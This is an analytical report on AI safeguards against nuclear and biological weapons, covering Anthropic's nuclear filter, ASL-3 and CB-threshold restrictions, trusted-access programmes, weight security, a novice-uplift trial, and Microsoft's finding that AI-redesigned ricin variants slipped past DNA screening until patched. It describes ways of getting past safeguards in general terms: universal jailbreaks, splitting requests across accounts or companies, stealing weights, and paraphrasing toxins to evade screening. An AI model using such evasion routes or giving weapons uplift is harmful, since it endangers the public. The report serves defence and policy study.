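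Anthropic already has the indicators, so it could keep the filter running without the agency. But it would lose the experts' advice on updating the list and their tests of newer models, which may be able to combine public facts in ways that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not. That is a serious weakness in a voluntary arrangement, because an unrelated dispute can end expert help that the company can't replace.

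### Objections to the filter

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to protect. The work of Phillips and Morland is good evidence against the general argument, because both used public sources to produce material that the government considered secret. She may still be right about the Claude models that NNSA tested, but outsiders can't judge without the findings. Even if she is right, the filter could help identify people who are trying to build a weapon.

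The public also cannot check the filter's scores, which come from the company that built it. The test prompts need to stay secret because they would show an attacker which questions to avoid. But Anthropic could publish the share of flags on real traffic that turn out to be false without revealing anything about bombs. One of the Energy Department's laboratories could also run a new test and release only the scores.

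The filter does nothing about models whose weights are public. Zhang and Henderson suggest that such weights might be "born secret" if people can retrieve nuclear information from them. They call for clear thresholds and a proper way for smaller developers to get government testing. NNSA could download and test a public model without asking its developer, but testing after release could only show how bad the problem was. The federal government's voluntary tests of hacking ability won't help with nuclear information, and Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reports that officials have excluded open-weight models from them.

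A more basic objection is that a design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are far harder to get than information. Phillips said he wanted his design to show the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson likewise ask whether governments should rely less on restricting information and more on measures further downstream. Their case is strong, because the filter would most hinder small groups with no physicists of their own, who are also among the least likely to obtain the material. A state that can enrich uranium already has engineers and can run a public model on its own computers. The filter still has some value, because Restricted Data includes how to produce the material, and help with that would weaken the main barrier to building a weapon.

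Working slowly was also less dangerous because the material was hard to get. Sixteen months passed between NNSA's first tests and the announcement of the filter, which is longer than the lead time in the IAPS proposal's biological scenario. A delay like that would be much more dangerous with a pathogen that someone could make from mail-order DNA.

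## Biological weapons: what AI developers and health agencies can do

Anthropic needed a government agency to tell it which conversations about nuclear weapons were dangerous. No law makes biology "born secret", as nuclear weapons information is in the US, so developers can hire specialists, read the published research and judge much more for themselves. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted models because of biological risks, each time without proof that the model could help someone make a weapon. But a developer controls only its own models. If someone releases a pathogen anyway, public bodies have to notice the outbreak, treat the sick and find whoever released it.

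### Restrictions before proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, sets thresholds for what a model can do. In 2025, a model crossed the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Models that cross it need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which make misuse harder and guard the model's weights against theft.

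Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections in May 2025, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's policy requires the stricter protections unless the company can show that a model is well below the threshold, and it could no longer show that, even though neither finding meant that a beginner could make a weapon with Opus 4. The company also wanted to find faults in its safeguards before it depended on them. It said it might remove the protections if further tests were reassuring, but a year later it was still using the ASL-3 filters on all its recent leading models.

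OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. The company rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent this rating while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The rating triggered extra safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that the model would refuse requests that might be meant to help make a bioweapon, and that other systems would flag suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI later treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way.

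I think of the two possible mistakes as unequal, and so did both companies.

AI companies have reason to add filters before anyone proves that a model can help make a biological weapon, because they can lift an unnecessary filter but can't take back advice that an attacker has already read. Getting proof would also be dangerous, since someone would have to make a pathogen with the model's help. But companies have made these decisions voluntarily and largely judged their own work, which is a weakness. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes a complaint in the newsletter Transformer that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies". OpenAI let the biosecurity group SecureBio test ChatGPT agent, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. But a researcher who tracks companies' safety claims objected in *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*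 that outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI met its own security standard.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged its newest model against two biological thresholds. The first, CB-1, covers helping people with basic training make known weapons. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic applied the CB-1 protections and concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but its *System Card* (2026) called that conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before.

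The most worrying evidence came from an exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six teams, each made up of a biologist and an AI expert, worked for 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the AI model made up for missing expertise.

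Other tests were more reassuring. Five teams of three used the model to plan a biological attack on paper, and every plan had at least one critical gap. The model's first plans were too optimistic, and it sometimes kept developing a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know whether they would work.

Anthropic responded by releasing the model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted organisations. It released Fable 5 to everyone, but had the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about bioweapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. It therefore restricted an ability that it said had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

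Speed was also a motive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also describes an August update that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday medical questions, but still not questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use it for their work.

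### What a developer can see and control

Anthropic trains its biology filters, like its nuclear filter, on artificial conversations, using written rules that separate prohibited, borderline and harmless uses. The filters check questions and answers during a conversation and can stop an answer. The ASL-3 filters aren't designed to block every textbook fact, because making a weapon takes many difficult steps and an attacker would need repeated help. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past the safeguards.

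Slower and more accurate filters examine conversations afterwards, too late to stop an answer, but they can show staff what the first filters missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and has contractors look for them on public forums and black markets. It then trains the filters on many variations of each jailbreak, and expects to close a gap within days or weeks. That is much faster than developing a vaccine, though an attacker could save a lot of advice in a week.

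Much of this depends on storing conversations. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests that look harmless individually. Customers objected. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that, until a new system was ready, eligible businesses could use the model with no data retained. Under the new system, customers will store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. This protects trade secrets, but Anthropic's reviewers may never see a malicious employee's conversations.

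Even a complete record doesn't reveal what someone intends. Scientists grow dangerous viruses to make live vaccines, and developed the blood pressure drug captopril from snake venom. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can therefore ask the same question. Account checks help by showing who is asking, and a developer can close a suspicious account or go to the police. But a banned user can return under another name or move to another company. Anthropic says people who copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Someone seeking help with a weapon might need only one, or could divide the questions among several companies so that none saw the whole plan.

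Trusted access gives vetted scientists the abilities that filters withhold from everyone else. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026 and started a biodefence programme around it in May. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists some of the first participants:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is developing better checks on DNA orders;
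- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is working on treatments for new biological threats;
- the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemics.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out the conditions of the company's biodefence programme, which include monitoring and possible loss of access. Government teams must also have experts review the model's scientific output. The programme excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. Anthropic runs a similar programme with the US government. Its first participants had enrolled by September, but Mythos 5.1 was then available only to American organisations, whereas OpenAI accepts applications from anywhere.

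Vetting establishes that a scientist works for a real institution, but the developer can't see how the scientist uses the results in the laboratory. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He would probably have passed these checks. His case supports continued monitoring of trusted users, but it is a poor reason to exclude them, since they include the people who would develop a treatment.

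A thief who stole a model's weights could avoid all these safeguards. Anthropic added more than 100 security measures for Opus 4, including a rule that an employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice.

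Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard doesn't cover states that specifically target the company. In 2025 Anthropic justified this by saying it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase such states' ability to do harm. That justification no longer holds, because in June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that a determined state could have "a significant chance" of obtaining those abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Yet it kept the same security standard while it worked on a better one. American intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, so this gap seems more serious than an occasional failure of the filters.

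If a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up all these controls, and users can remove the model's refusals with further training. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 standard that a model with public weights might be unable to pass the standard's safety tests for this reason. Before release, the developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the weights. Filters on private models therefore limit access to dangerous help only until a downloadable model can provide it.

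### Whether models help novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best evidence, from a laboratory trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Participants attempted a series of tasks that simulated the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

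These percentages are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success or failure would noticeably change the result. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial is therefore compatible with AI doubling a novice's chance of success, but it is good evidence against a fivefold increase. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

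The trial tested models from mid-2025, about a year older than Mythos 5. Newer models may be better at explaining why an experiment failed, or may need less skilful prompting. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic's 2026 exercises used newer models, but its attack-planning teams included PhD biologists and never had to carry out their plans. In its chemical weapons exercise, only three people worked without the model, too few for a precise comparison.

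For now, trained teams are a greater worry than complete beginners. Anthropic found that people with more scientific knowledge got more from Mythos 5, and that its abilities declined quickly when users guided it badly. This fits the trial's result, because novices would struggle to notice a wrong answer or perform a delicate procedure. Simple account checks are also less useful against trained teams, which are more likely to have a respectable laboratory and a plausible research project.

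### What only public bodies can do

OpenAI acknowledges in its biodefence plan that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, factories and hospitals. An AI developer can help scientists design a vaccine, but it can't approve one, inspect someone else's laboratory or put anyone in quarantine. In the United States, several public bodies share these powers.

| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
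| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Declare a public health emergency; protect makers of vaccines and drugs from most lawsuits |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS | Track disease; quarantine travellers from abroad or between states; with the Agriculture Department, regulate laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS | Allow emergency use of vaccines, drugs and tests before full approval |
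| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of HHS | Pay companies to develop and produce vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies |
| FBI | Investigate biological weapons crimes, including attempts and threats |
| Intelligence agencies | Collect secret information about foreign weapons programmes |

These powers have gaps. The CDC relies on state health departments for most of its information about outbreaks, and states generally share it voluntarily. Its laboratory rules apply to a list of known pathogens and toxins, so a newly designed pathogen might not be covered. The criminal law is broader, because it covers any biological agent that someone intends to use as a weapon. But the FBI needs a reason to investigate, and an AI developer may be the first to see evidence of a threat.

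Developing a vaccine takes longer. Moderna chose the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of researchers publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months later. Clinical trials and manufacturing took most of that time, so an AI model that speeds up design would save only part of it. CEPI aims to cut the whole process to 100 days, but a virus could spread around the world in that time.

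The health agencies still have most of their legal powers, but they lost staff and projects in 2025. In March, HHS announced that it would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000, with about 2,400 of the cuts at the CDC, though it later reinstated some employees. In August, it began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and said the money would go to other kinds of vaccines. Many vaccine scientists disagreed, partly because manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus unusually quickly. During the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic were adding safeguards because they feared their models might help cause an outbreak.

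### Is scattered responsibility the main weakness?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials, argued in its 2015 *National Blueprint for Biodefense* that the country's main problem was a lack of central leadership and that the Vice President should take charge. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the national biodefence strategy lacked clear processes and roles for joint decisions. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025. The IAPS proposal would give HHS the lead on biological weapons, so a worried developer would at least know whom to call.

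Some of the division is useful, however. Patients may speak more openly to a doctor than to an FBI agent, and intelligence agencies can't share everything they know with a state health department. A single leader also can't distribute a vaccine until one has been developed. The government's Covid vaccine programme put health and military officials under joint leadership, but it also spent billions of dollars on factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It is hard to tell how much of its success came from the leadership rather than the money.

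After the cuts of 2025, lost capacity is probably a more urgent problem than divided responsibility when treating an outbreak. Divided responsibility matters more before an outbreak, while a developer is still testing a model. Anthropic knows what its model can do, the intelligence agencies know which states might want it, and BARDA can pay for countermeasures. If one agency were required to coordinate them, BARDA could start work on a treatment months before the model's abilities became widely available.

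## DNA synthesis companies repair their screening after an AI test

DNA synthesis companies can act after the AI developer and before the health agencies, by refusing to make what a model has designed. In autumn 2023, two Microsoft researchers found that these companies' screening software missed toxins that AI tools had redesigned. The tools were open-source, so no developer could withdraw them or check who was using them. So the people who made and used the screening software had to repair it, and they had a first repair within two weeks.

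### How a company screens an order

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a DNA synthesis company. The scientist sends the company a sequence of DNA letters and receives a vial of the DNA within days.

Before making the DNA, the company uses software to compare the order with a database of sequences of concern. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a review from July 2026, explains that the software compares both the DNA letters and the protein they encode. The protein comparison is necessary because many different DNA sequences encode the same protein.

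According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, governments don't organise their lists of dangerous organisms and toxins by sequence. So the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body whose members agree to screen orders, works on a shared database of sequences. In 2025 it set up a separate group to agree with outside experts on what screening software should catch.

If the match is close enough, the software flags the order and a person reviews it. Many flags are false alarms, partly because dangerous organisms share harmless genes with their relatives. The reviewer has to work out what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. For example, a university laboratory that publishes research on antidotes might receive part of a toxin gene that the company would refuse to sell to an unknown buyer.

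The company also checks the customer's identity and institution, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. It can then fill the order, refuse it or report the customer to the police. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, says that free software has made checking sequences cheap, but that checking customers still takes a lot of work. It cites a study in which an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate.

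### Why the DNA company is usually the last gatekeeper

A design on a computer can't poison or infect anyone until someone makes it. The company that receives the DNA order is usually the last that can see the design and stop it from being made. IFP and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to laboratory safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous virus requires synthetic DNA, and a DNA order reveals much more about the buyer's plans than an order for pipettes does. DNA long enough to encode a gene is also hard to make at home. About 200 companies worldwide sell it, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

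However, some laboratories can print DNA on their own benchtop machines, so they don't need to order it. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that in 2023 the US government encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their buyers. That check identifies the buyer but not what they will later print. An attacker who can get a natural pathogen doesn't need synthetic DNA at all. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked in a laboratory that already held the bacteria.

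### How Microsoft told the defenders

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, whether AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its shape but screening software no longer recognised it. Wittmann used a computer to design thousands of versions of ricin, a poison found in castor beans.

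The researchers took these sequences to two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The sequences passed both companies' screening software. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that there were four companies, but Microsoft's own accounts name only those two.

Horvitz quietly shared the finding with a few people, including biosecurity officials at the White House. One of them, Greg McKelvey, advised the researchers at the workshop not to distribute their paper. An official at the White House science office called the weakness the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In software, a zero day is a flaw that attackers could exploit before defenders have had time to respond.

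Horvitz and Wittmann then brought in Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. In deciding whom it could safely tell, the group reasoned that anyone skilled enough to repeat the experiment in a few hours might as well join, because keeping the news from them would protect nothing. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff and modelled the group on a computer emergency response team, which handles software flaws. The group eventually included members from other makers of screening software, the two DNA companies, a British university and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva.

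Participants gave the dates below in a Microsoft Research podcast.

| When | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Researchers found the weakness | Two DNA companies, some workshop participants and a few officials |
| One to two weeks later | Makers of the major screening tools patched them | The companies doing the repair |
| About July 2024 | The group explained the weakness and the patches to the IGSC | DNA companies in the consortium |
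| December 2024 | The group published a first version of its paper | The public, without many of the details |
| October 2025 | *Science* published the full study | The public, with sensitive data available only on application |

The first patch came quickly because it only had to recognise rewritten ricin. The group then spent months testing whether the patches also worked on other proteins. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a confidential two-year project, including ten months of work with partners on testing methods and patches. Wittmann said that the group spent a year and a half or more deciding what to publish and how.

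Keeping the weakness secret for so long meant that DNA companies outside the group couldn't take extra care over it. But waiting to tell them was probably right, at least until the patches worked. The design tools were already public, so defenders had time to prepare only until attackers noticed what the tools could do. Telling every company before a patch was ready would have risked a leak, and most of them would have had nothing to install.

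The case closely resembles the biological scenario in the 2024 IAPS proposal, except that no federal agency led the response. Microsoft found the weakness and coordinated the response, with advice from White House officials. That worked because Horvitz could call the chief executive of a DNA company and get an answer, which a graduate student who found the same weakness might have struggled to do.

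### What the patches caught

For the larger test, the group chose 72 proteins. Sixty-two were toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 came from viruses. According to *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, a report on the website of the Alabama public radio station WBHM, the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants. They ran the variants through four screening tools before and after the repair.

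Most of the variants probably wouldn't work as toxins, so a raw count of those that passed screening would be misleading. The researchers used software to predict each variant's shape, then assessed how reliable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original protein. Variants that scored high on both measures were the most likely to be dangerous.

Before the repair, results varied widely, and Wittmann said some tools flagged barely any of the most likely variants. The *Science* paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* reports that the repaired tools caught 97% of these variants on average.

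A 3% miss rate could matter if someone placed many orders. If each order had an independent 3% chance of passing screening, at least one of 20 would pass about 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). In practice the orders wouldn't be independent, because the first flag should make a company check all of that customer's orders. Companies therefore need to keep records and act on flags, even when the software catches nearly everything.

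### What a computer study can prove

Nobody in the study made any of the redesigned toxins. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says only that the new versions "potentially" kept their function. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but a small error in the wrong place can make it useless, and a prediction of shape may miss that error. The study therefore shows that the software failed to recognise certain sequences, but not that an attacker could have used them to poison anyone.

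Later laboratory work supports some of this caution. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used AI tools to redesign harmless proteins, then tested them in the laboratory. The results suggested that the tools might not be good enough to make a protein that still works and differs enough from the original to pass the patched software. This is reassuring about the variants that the patches miss, but less so about the old software, which also missed variants that had changed less.

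The study also tested only how companies screen sequences, not how they screen customers. Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies knew that the sequences came from Microsoft, so they didn't have to decide whether a customer was suspicious. An attacker with a sequence that passed screening would still need a believable institution and purpose. The protection this gives depends on how carefully the company checks them.

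In 2026, Wittmann and colleagues gave the four patched tools a harder test, with sequences in a form that is more difficult to recognise. It used 5,505 dangerous sequences, either original or redesigned, and 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools did well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of these last two did better.

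These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the tools. The researchers reused designs from the first study and chose redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught. The results therefore provide little evidence about the variants that got through the first time, or about what newer AI models can design. The team also included people who make or sell the screening tools. Their involvement made the repair possible, but an outside laboratory using newly designed sequences would better measure how well the tools work now.

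James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the IGSC, has suggested repeating the exercise every six months. That seems reasonable, since the design tools in the study were already two years old when *Science* published it.

### Who may see the sensitive data

When the researchers submitted their paper to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the details it omitted. Other scientists would need these details to check the results or build better screening, but an attacker could use them too. The experts and officials the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish.

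The team did not publish the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the tools had caught, or the computer code. It judged that the record would help an attacker more than the sequences alone, and that working code could help a great deal. IBBIS holds the material and decides who may see it, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous parts.

Applicants give their name, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS, said the process borrows from how DNA companies check customers. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why, and IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons so that they can respond. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Under the arrangement, material can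 be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

Software researchers usually publish a flaw's details once the maker has had time to repair it, often 90 days. Publication does little harm to anyone who has installed the patch, and it helps others avoid the same mistake. With DNA screening, the details can stay dangerous after the repair. The weakness lies in the method itself, which looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, and the patches only make the software better at spotting that resemblance. Details of what the software missed could therefore help someone attack the patched version too. This justifies restricting some material for longer than software researchers would, though it makes the findings harder to check.

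IBBIS's control over access adds to that problem. Alexanian worked on the study, and Microsoft pays for the access programme, so a scientist who wants to challenge the results has to apply to an organisation that helped produce them. There is no sign that IBBIS has refused anyone for the wrong reasons, but it could make the arrangement easier to trust, without revealing any sequences, by publishing how many people apply and how many it rejects.

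### Tests of what companies ship

The patches help only the companies that install them, and some companies don't screen at all. Microsoft says that companies around the world have adopted the patches, but doesn't say how many. The IGSC has more than 40 members in 10 countries, including some of the largest DNA synthesis companies. Companies outside it may also screen, but they haven't promised their competitors that they will.

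Suppose half of all companies screen orders, and their software recognises half of redesigned toxins (both figures are invented). If an attacker picks a company at random, the software catches the order 25% of the time. A patch that raises recognition to 97% would increase this to about 49%, while persuading every company to use the unpatched software would increase it to 50%. For an ordinary toxin that the unpatched software already recognises, the patch makes no difference, and only getting more companies to screen would help.

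IFP makes a similar argument about priorities, saying that attackers don't need AI to disguise an order when some companies will fill it without checking. It cites a 2025 study that suggested many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other experts disputed the study's methods, but IFP says several unpublished tests, developed with industry and governments, support the general conclusion.

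IFP's own researchers also had a short piece of the Ebola virus's genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. This is weaker evidence, because a short piece can't cause Ebola and the company might have asked questions about a longer one. But it suggests the company wasn't checking its customers very carefully.

The unpublished tests have the same problem as Microsoft's data. An attacker could use a list of companies that failed to choose where to order. But while the results are unpublished, customers can't identify and reward careful companies, and outsiders can't check IFP's claim. Testers could publish the overall failure rate and privately send each company its own result. People could then see whether screening was improving.

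Tests of screening software are easier to share. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends building on benchmarks from NIST, the federal standards agency. A benchmark can show that a tool recognises dangerous sequences, but only a realistic test order can show whether a company has switched the tool on and whether its staff respond properly to a flag. As long as screening is voluntary, a company that fails such a test can ignore the result.

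### Screening by function

Even if every company installed the patches, screening would still depend on whether an ordered sequence resembles something already in a database. No database could list every possible protein. Proteins consist of 20 kinds of amino acid, and an average protein is about 300 amino acids long, which allows 20³⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁹⁰, combinations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe.

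Screening by function would instead predict what a protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper from May 2026, argues that this is feasible because only a small part of that enormous range could work in a living thing. A working protein has to obey physical and chemical limits, which a model can learn. The paper proposes starting with toxins and later moving on to the more complex ways pathogens cause disease. Toxins are a simpler place to start because a single protein can be a toxin, while a virus depends on several proteins working together inside a host.

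No screening tool that predicts a sequence's function is ready for companies to use. Wittmann and colleagues say that early work has begun, but that it is unclear whether software could predict function from a short or heavily altered sequence. Companies might also have to consider a customer's other orders to judge the danger. Current AI models seem largely unable to design working proteins so unfamiliar that only function-based screening would catch them.

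That may not last. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a free screening system that relies on known sequences. Its developers write that such screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but that protein design will gradually undermine it. Because they built the system, their prediction is a fairly strong reason to start work on a replacement early.

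If companies screened proteins by function, an attacker could use the screening program to find out which dangerous new designs were worth making, so companies would have to guard it carefully. The program would also flag useful medicines, because a protein that is poisonous in one dose may treat disease in another. Companies would still need to know who had ordered a protein and why.

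## Rules that make DNA synthesis companies screen orders

The DNA companies that repaired their software after Microsoft's test did so by choice. As of December 2026, no federal law requires American companies to check their orders or customers, so even the last company able to stop a dangerous design can fill the order without looking at it. The US government advised DNA companies for years, and in 2024 it began setting conditions for some of their customers. A Senate bill would instead require the companies to do the checks.

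### From advice to conditions on grants

In 2002 microbiologists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that gene synthesis could be misused. Private groups responded first, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software that DNA companies could choose to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2010 HHS followed with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, which was also voluntary.

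IFP gives several reasons why many companies still don't screen. The checks cost money, while most of the benefit goes to the public. No one is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the risk seems remote. And unless companies keep records, investigators would struggle to trace a weapon's DNA to the company that made it, so careless companies have little fear of being caught.

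In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tried to change this through research grants. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from companies that followed certain rules. But companies only had to declare that they screened, and IFP says later test orders showed that some did it badly.

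In May 2025, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and asked for proposals for new laws within 180 days. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argued that Congress should write the requirement into law, because companies have less reason to invest in screening if the rules may change with each administration.

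The replacement came 15 months late, and in the meantime it was hard to tell which rules applied. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the administration as having scrapped the framework, but Ram (2026), writing in the legal news service Law360 on 2 October, treated its next deadline as binding. He warned that companies would have to screen by function from 13 October, but the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives the same date for a change in the 2024 framework's screening rules, so the deadline came from that framework, which the White House replaced 23 days later.

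### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages over 340 days and will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main rules. Anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from a certified "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a supplier must:

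- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) through screening software that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The old framework required suppliers to check stretches of 200 letters of DNA and relied on their word that they had. NIST will now test both the suppliers and the screening software. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which should make universities careful about where their staff buy DNA.

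NIST has yet to write the standards for screening and customer checks, or to settle which sequences count as dangerous. Its duties under the policy depend on available funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but says it is uncertain whether NIST will get the money.

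The policy doesn't apply to anyone who buys DNA with private money, which is a larger gap. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker using private money can order from the second kind of supplier without breaking any purchasing rule. A later administration can also change the policy without asking Congress.

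### What the Senate bill would require

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and for companies that make or resell the machines that make it. The rules would apply regardless of how the customer is funded, and they would cover foreign companies with American customers. They would not cover firms that only resell DNA made by others, or American companies that sell only abroad.

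Companies would have to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy and screen orders against a list of sequences of concern that Commerce would maintain. They would also need a way to send information about suspicious orders to a central system without exposing customers' secrets. The system would check for split orders, in which a buyer gets pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies. A single company couldn't detect this from its own orders.

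To make sure companies comply, Commerce would set up audits and have testers place dangerous-looking orders at random intervals. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. If it didn't, it could lose its certification, and nobody who receives federal funds could then buy from it.

The Attorney General could also sue. A court could order the violator to stop and to pay up to $750,000 if it is a company, or up to $500,000 if it is an individual. IFP puts a typical gene order at $70 to $210, so $750,000 is the revenue from roughly 3,600 to 10,700 orders. That could ruin a small firm but might have little effect on a large one. The bill doesn't specify whether each violation would count separately.

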